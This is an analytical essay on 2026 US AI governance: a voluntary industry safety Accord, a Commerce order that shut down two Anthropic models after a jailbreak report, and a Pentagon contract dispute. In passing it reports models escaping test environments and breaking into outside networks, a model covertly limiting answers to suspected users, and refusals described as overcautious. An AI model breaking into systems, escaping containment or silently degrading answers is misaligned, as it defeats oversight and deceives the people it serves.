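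The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking, but the auditor reports to the company's own board. The Accord does not require the company to publish the findings or send them to a regulator, so a board could know that a safeguard was failing while the public and the government did not. The Accord also describes who should check the controls in much more detail than how good the controls have to be. A company could have all four layers in place and still decide for itself how much risk of a cyberattack to accept.

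Mascellino reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that breaks it may therefore deserve blame, but does not break the law by doing so. Trump also compared the agreement to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

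Officials and executives described the signing differently. Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". According to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026), Zuckerberg also called it "a start" and said "the whole industry could come to" it. Amodei wants frontier development to slow down and Zuckerberg does not, so an agreement that has to satisfy both is unlikely to require much that either company would find painful.

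### The bill that failed on the same day

The Senate was considering a compulsory alternative to voluntary pledges while the executives were at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board new models at least 45 days before release, write safety plans, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

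Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. His objection alone blocked the mandatory review bill that day, but it doesn't show how the Senate would have voted. Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law must also deal with the growing number of differing state laws. He was working on another bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

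Support for mandatory rules was not strictly partisan. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, argued the same day for mandatory national-security testing before release. But House Speaker Mike Johnson did not commit to any legislation after lunch with the executives.

A president who has only the Accord to point to depends on the executives' consent, as the strong claim says, but that dependence was a political choice. Warner's bill would have secured the early access and the incident reports by law, and an elected senator stopped it. Executives could not have vetoed the bill, though they can lobby people who can. A developer would still have had to do much of the engineering work, but as a legal obligation.

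### Deadlines in December and January

On 3 December the White House attached dates to parts of the Accord. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. (Reuters lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.)

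The dates make the promise easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask Meta or Nvidia who its auditor is, and a company that can't name one will have missed the deadline. Schelling complained that nobody could have checked even this much under the Marshall Plan.

Companies are to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so the first auditors may start work without an agreed standard to audit against. An auditor whom the company selects and pays also has some reason to avoid offending it. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, but there the law prescribes standards and punishes false accounts. The January standards are therefore very important. If they set a time limit for detecting an agent that has entered an outside system, for instance, an auditor can find that a company missed it. Almost any company could pass if the standards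 require only "appropriate" monitoring.

As of early December 2026, neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies have kept this part of the promise.

### What an executive's signature is worth

An ordinary contract signed by a chief executive usually binds the company, and the other party can sue if the company fails to perform. The Accord gives nobody an obvious right to sue. Its signatures matter only if the signatories can make their companies carry out the commitments, and if they or their successors continue to want to.

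Zuckerberg has about as much power to do this as any executive of a large public company. He controls a majority of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot remove him for spending money on safety. If he decides that Meta will have four layers of controls, it very probably will.

Zuckerberg's voting control makes his promise easier to carry out but not much more credible, because the same votes let him change his mind. They also let him choose Meta's directors, including those who would sit on the independent committee in the Accord's fourth layer, and at the next election he can replace any director who disagrees with him. English kings before 1688 were in a somewhat similar position. They had ample power to repay their lenders but were poor borrowers because nobody could make them do it.

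Anthropic instead divides control between a trust and its co-founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's filing to sell shares to the public, which gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a majority of the board. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

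Amodei cannot commit Anthropic quite as Zuckerberg can commit Meta, because he shares the founders' vote with six other people and answers to a board whose majority he does not elect. That could make Anthropic's promise more reliable, since directors elected by the trust could insist on the audits even if Amodei no longer wanted them. But the Accord does not require them to insist, and the trust's powers can be amended. Public shareholders might want the company to keep its promise, or to drop it if it is expensive, but they have almost no say.

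No voting structure can guarantee that the engineering will work, either. An executive may sincerely promise that the company's models will not break into outside systems, and then discover that one has. Putnam would call this involuntary defection. The Accord's internal controls are meant to reduce it, but several signatories had already found that a model could escape a test environment they thought was secure.

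### Is there any penalty?

The Accord carries no fine, so F is zero in the formula p × e × F + R ≥ G. Only the loss of reputation (R) can then outweigh the gain from breaking the Accord (G).

R in turn depends on whether anyone finds out. Suppose again that a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early. If there is an even chance that the public learns of it, the reputational damage would have to be worth at least $1 billion to deter the developer. If the chance is one in ten, the figure rises to $5 billion. Since the auditors' findings can stay inside the company, the chance may well be low for anything less dramatic than a break-in at someone else's computers.

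Reputation could still be a powerful restraint on companies this valuable, since a trillion-dollar company that loses 0.1% of its value loses $1 billion. But investors may also reward speed. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves or maximise the value of those offerings. The evidence from September is slightly discouraging. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, weeks after the company had disclosed its models' break-ins, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Neither company seems to have expected its safety failures to drive investors away, though both might have been worth more without them.

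If an agency wrote the four layers into its contracts, a company that falsely certified its controls could lose the business and, under the False Claims Act, might owe three times the government's losses. The Accord contains no such clause. An agency can also decline to renew a contract, but it will hesitate if its staff rely on the model. Such threats work best against a company that has close competitors and earns a lot from the government.

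Prosecutors have another kind of leverage. They use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to judge whether a company's programme for obeying the law is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since 2024 it has included questions about managing the risks of AI. Prosecutors might treat a company more leniently if it had working audits, and less leniently if it had promised the president audits and never set them up. But the guidance matters only once prosecutors suspect a crime. Quietly failing to form a safety team would not be a crime, so the guidance would leave F at zero.

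Consumer law comes closer to punishing the broken promise itself. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It might do so if a company falsely claimed in public that auditors check its model and consumers had reason to care. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating a binding 2012 order about privacy. But for a first deception, the commission usually has to begin by obtaining such an order, and it may be reluctant to pursue companies over an agreement that the president described as only morally binding. In the formula, F is possible here but e is small.

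The remaining deterrent is the threat of a law. According to the Accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and the 2023 pledges were likewise supposed to last until regulation arrived. A company might keep its pledge to persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary. But if a breach would raise the chance of a new law by 10 percentage points, and the law would cost the company $2 billion, the expected cost of the breach is $200 million, less than the $500 million gain. The chance would have to rise by more than 25 points for the company to lose money by breaching.

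On the day of the signing, such an increase looked unlikely. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Also, not every company would see a law as a punishment. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A developer that already faced binding rules in California and New York might accept the duty of care and the blocking power in exchange for the override of state laws. And if executives who publicly ask for regulation mean it, they should not fear it much.

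The threat would be far stronger after a disaster. Schatz told reporters that if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, the Senate should return to Washington to deal with it. Companies have good reason to fear causing such an event, with or without the Accord. A developer that skips an audit and expects no disaster to result has much less to fear from Congress.

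## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday morning, US officials asked the company to withdraw them. They failed to persuade it, so the government issued an order, and by about ten o'clock that night Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer in the world. The case is an unusually clear example of a government obtaining a company's compliance without its consent.

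The two products shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing.

### From release to shutdown

Two people close to Anthropic said officials knew that Fable was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the other said officials had helped test the model and approved its release.

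But parts of the government were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

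That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

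On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The models were offline less than five hours later.

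The two sides still disagree about that afternoon. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic put its product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding about a narrow and minor problem. Both accounts could be largely true. A company may well refuse to recall its best product on 90 minutes' notice over an unexplained threat, and officials may well decline to wait if they believe a cyber weapon is on public sale.

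### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The letter, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". It didn't tell the company to shut anything down. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto, a Canadian on a temporary visa in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

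Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people sign up for such a service with an email address, aren't asked their nationality, and can disguise their location with cheap software. Because the order took effect immediately and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the company turned the models off for Americans too.

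The government could thus compel a complete shutdown in an evening, but not a selective one. To keep Fable available only to Americans, it would have needed Anthropic to build an identity check, which takes time and engineers. The shutdown also cut off users the government had no wish to hurt, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey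 Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's stated concern, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, fits that regulation.

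A rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, though a defender of the order might answer that spies do not give their real nationality when they open an account. The letter also never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone who uses Fable sends a request to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, and the model's weights never leave the company. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau had issued opinions, still on its website in June, that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology.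 Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that the department lacked this power. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle a doubt.

The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government would reply by citing distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, so that access alone gives away some of the technology. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A patient engineer can work backwards from object code to the source code, but the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model count as one.

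Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This might justify controlling those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

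### The customer who sued

A lawsuit filed against the government on 23 June could have settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion as an American company, based in San Jose, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it and had obeyed the order under threat.

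The models came back about a week later and Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge in that case decided whether the order was lawful.

This complicates the distinction between consent and compliance. If the order exceeded the department's powers, Anthropic could lawfully have refused it, so obeying was partly a choice. But to find out whether the order was lawful, the company would have had to go to court under threat of prosecution while preparing to sell shares to the public. It was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it did not join Legion's case. Even a ruling against the government would not have given Anthropic a veto, because Congress could have passed a law granting the missing power.

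### How the dispute ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer knows how to build.

On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable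 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what people ask a model and what it answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new jailbreak. Anthropic thinks that making a model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

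Overcautious safeguards can also weaken security. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's network during a test. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the center thought this of the old safeguards, the original order is harder to explain, because Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that the Commerce Department does such evaluations at this center.

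Anthropic had argued from the start that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

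These results are good evidence that the jailbreak itself did little harm, but they don't fully address officials' worry about what else the safeguards were holding back. An administration official said that other models did not match Mythos, and Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The dispute is therefore about whether a small gap in the safeguards made a large one likely. Before the release, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours looking for a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, and did not find one.

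The company also made four commitments to the government, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
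- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic separately began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they enable, how little effort those attacks take, and how easily people can find the technique. A shared scale might have prevented much of the argument in June, when one side spoke of a cyber weapon and the other of routine defensive work. But developers wrote the first draft, so officials still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

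The commitments are voluntary, but they have stronger backing than the White House Accord of September. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep its word. Breaking these promises therefore carries a definite risk for Anthropic, however a court might eventually rule on his power to reimpose them.

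### What the government could compel

The shutdown is strong evidence against the claim that leaders need executives' free agreement. Amodei resisted the request to withdraw Fable, but this delayed the shutdown by only a few hours. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its last funding round and had hundreds of millions of users, yet it obeyed the same evening.

The order was also about the easiest kind to enforce. Anyone with an account could see whether Fable was still running, so a violation would almost certainly have been detected, and the government had shown that it was ready to act. Only one company had to comply, and it only had to take the models offline. The order could not have worked on Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer does not take instructions from Lutnick, or on a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers.

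The government depended on companies much more for information. Officials had apparently seen Fable before its release without objecting, then acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The security agencies' earlier worries make it plausible that the government had gathered other evidence, but the timing suggests that the call at least prompted the decision.

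However, the warning came from Amazon, not Anthropic. A government that can hear from several companies depends less on the candour of any one of them, but it has to consider their motives. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to damage its product. The next warning could come from a competitor that would gain from a rival's shutdown.

Only Anthropic's engineers could readily repair the model, which supports the weaker claim about expertise. Government testers could check the new classifier, but Anthropic had to train it. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) expects this kind of dependence to grow, because governments that want to control how people use AI will rely on developers to monitor users and spot suspicious activity.

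But the government needed Anthropic's engineers only because it wanted Fable back. If officials had been content to keep the model off the market, they could have left the order in place unless a court blocked it. Anthropic was losing business every day, which gave it a strong reason to do the work. The government depended on the company's skills and used the ban to make sure Anthropic supplied them.

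### What the reversal did to American promises

The order made it easier to believe an American promise to stop a domestic company from selling a model. Before June, a foreign government could reasonably have doubted that President Trump would ever do this, because he had put off an executive order partly to avoid slowing American companies down. Now it had seen him do it, at considerable cost to a leading American company. Developers noticed too. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

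Promises of access became less believable for the same reason. The European Union negotiated for weeks to use Mythos and lost the offer within days of getting it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order made no exception for allies, and nobody consulted them. A ministry deciding whether to build its cyber defences on an American model has to allow for another sudden loss of access, perhaps during an attack.

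Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the order undercut the administration's programme to export American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad. The US government later added safeguards, but Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. The comparison with the Snowden leaks is somewhat unfair because the 2026 order lasted only 18 days, but it shows how long distrust can outlast the policy that caused it.

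The quick reversal showed that Washington will correct a damaging mistake, but it would reassure allies more if they could tell why the government changed its mind. Lutnick gave Anthropic no details of the threat in June and settled with the company in private, so an ally cannot work out what would trigger another ban or how long it would last. James I's lenders had a similar difficulty because they could not tell when he would repay them.

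The damage was partial. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* finds that trust between American and European cyber specialists stayed strong after years of joint operations. In the last week of June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while the controls still applied to most of their organisations. An executive at the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments will work with the American system where they can and "build around" what they can't.

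Allies have to trust AI companies as well as Washington. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* recalls that Anthropic apologised on 11 June because Fable had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology. An American law guaranteeing allies access would not have prevented that.

In their August letter, the five senators, all Democrats, asked the administration for its criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions, an appeals process for companies, and its plans to avoid cutting off allies. They also wanted Congress to put the rules into statute. Published rules could still allow an emergency shutdown while requiring officials to give reasons and to lift the ban once the developer met known conditions. Allies could then plan for the risk, and a later commerce secretary would find it harder to change the terms by letter.

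## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, had wanted Anthropic to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose, which was harder to compel than a shutdown. Anthropic refused.

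### What the department asked for

The fullest public account of the conflict is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out many undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting machines kill without a human decision.

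For a long time, nobody seemed to object to these two limits. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons work, in which a mistake could have grave consequences. Better engineering might eventually make Claude reliable enough for that work, but it would probably also make the surveillance problem worse.

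On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

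Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. He wrote that it was up to the commander-in-chief to decide how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced the designation, which he formally made on 3 March.

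The word "veto" overstates what Anthropic had asked for, since the department could buy another company's model for the two prohibited uses. But officials had some reason to worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. Lin described this as an offer to relax the terms, but a commander who might have to call a supplier during an operation would probably disagree.

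### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or commanding forces. It applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition that covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its use.

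The designation restricts other companies through their government contracts. For example, a firm that builds a command system for the army cannot hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on it. Hegseth went much further in his announcement, forbidding any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

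According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. These assurances concerned the designation under § 3252, so contractors cannot safely assume that they also apply to the designation under the 2018 act.

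The announcement alarmed customers the law did not cover. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A company that refuses a government request may therefore lose more in other business than in the government contract itself.

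### Could the Defense Production Act have forced Anthropic to agree?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Hegseth threatened to use the act but never did, so no court has ruled on whether it would have worked. The act would most easily support an order to keep supplying an existing product. Its regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms. The department could have replied that the rule covers only matters like price and payment. An order to retrain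 Claude would have been harder to defend, because Anthropic could have argued that the department was demanding a product the company did not make.

The restrictions existed only in the contract, though. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military typed into Claude. If an order had removed the restrictions, officials could have tried the forbidden uses the same day. But Claude might have refused some requests, and an order could not have made it reliable enough to control weapons. To fix these problems, the department would have needed Anthropic's engineers, who might not have done their best work if forced.

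Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that the company endangered it.

### Two courts and two designations

On 9 March Anthropic sued in California to challenge the president's order and the designation under the older law. It challenged the designation under the 2018 act in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court Congress allows to hear such cases. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures challenged in California. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her remark that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It was reluctant to manage the military's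 AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government's reasons changed during the California case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then turned to the risk that the company might tamper with a future version.

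On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a risk, and that officials had punished it for criticising them in public. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a company can be a risk without intending harm. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions indefinitely. On free speech, the majority held that officials excluded Anthropic for refusing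 a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The rulings are partly compatible because the two laws define risk differently. The disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. The timing partly supports Lin, since the restrictions had been in force for two years before anyone called them a supply-chain risk. But it also fits the majority's explanation, because the department had not previously demanded their removal and been refused.

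Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation was void, the other was in force, and Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing.

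Anthropic was free to refuse the new terms, and neither court thought the department had to keep buying Claude. The lawsuits are about whether the department could also penalise the company for refusing.

### How quickly the military replaced Claude

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not an impartial judge. Hegseth's January instruction suggests that the deal allowed any lawful use, whatever technical safeguards it included. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

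The Pentagon found a willing supplier much faster than it could make the switch. Civilian agencies could drop Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself about six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

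They came close to that date. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but needed longer because Claude was built into so many systems. One was the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. The change took a little over seven months.

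This is good evidence that the military could replace Claude, but it shows little about how well the replacements work. Analysts may get worse answers from the new models. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. Officials apparently did not think another company's model would do as well, at least for cyber defence.

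### When one company's refusal matters

A rough formula for what a refusal costs a government is:

T × L + H × D

T is the number of months the government has no working model, and L is its loss in each of those months. D is its monthly loss from using a worse replacement, and H is the number of months the replacement takes to catch up once it is in use.

Suppose the military would lose $50 million for every month without a model, and would then lose $5 million a month for a year because the new one was slightly worse. If the old supplier walked out at once and switching took seven months, the refusal would cost $350 million plus $60 million. If the supplier kept working until the replacement was ready, the cost would be only the $60 million. (Money is obviously a poor measure of what an army loses in a war.)

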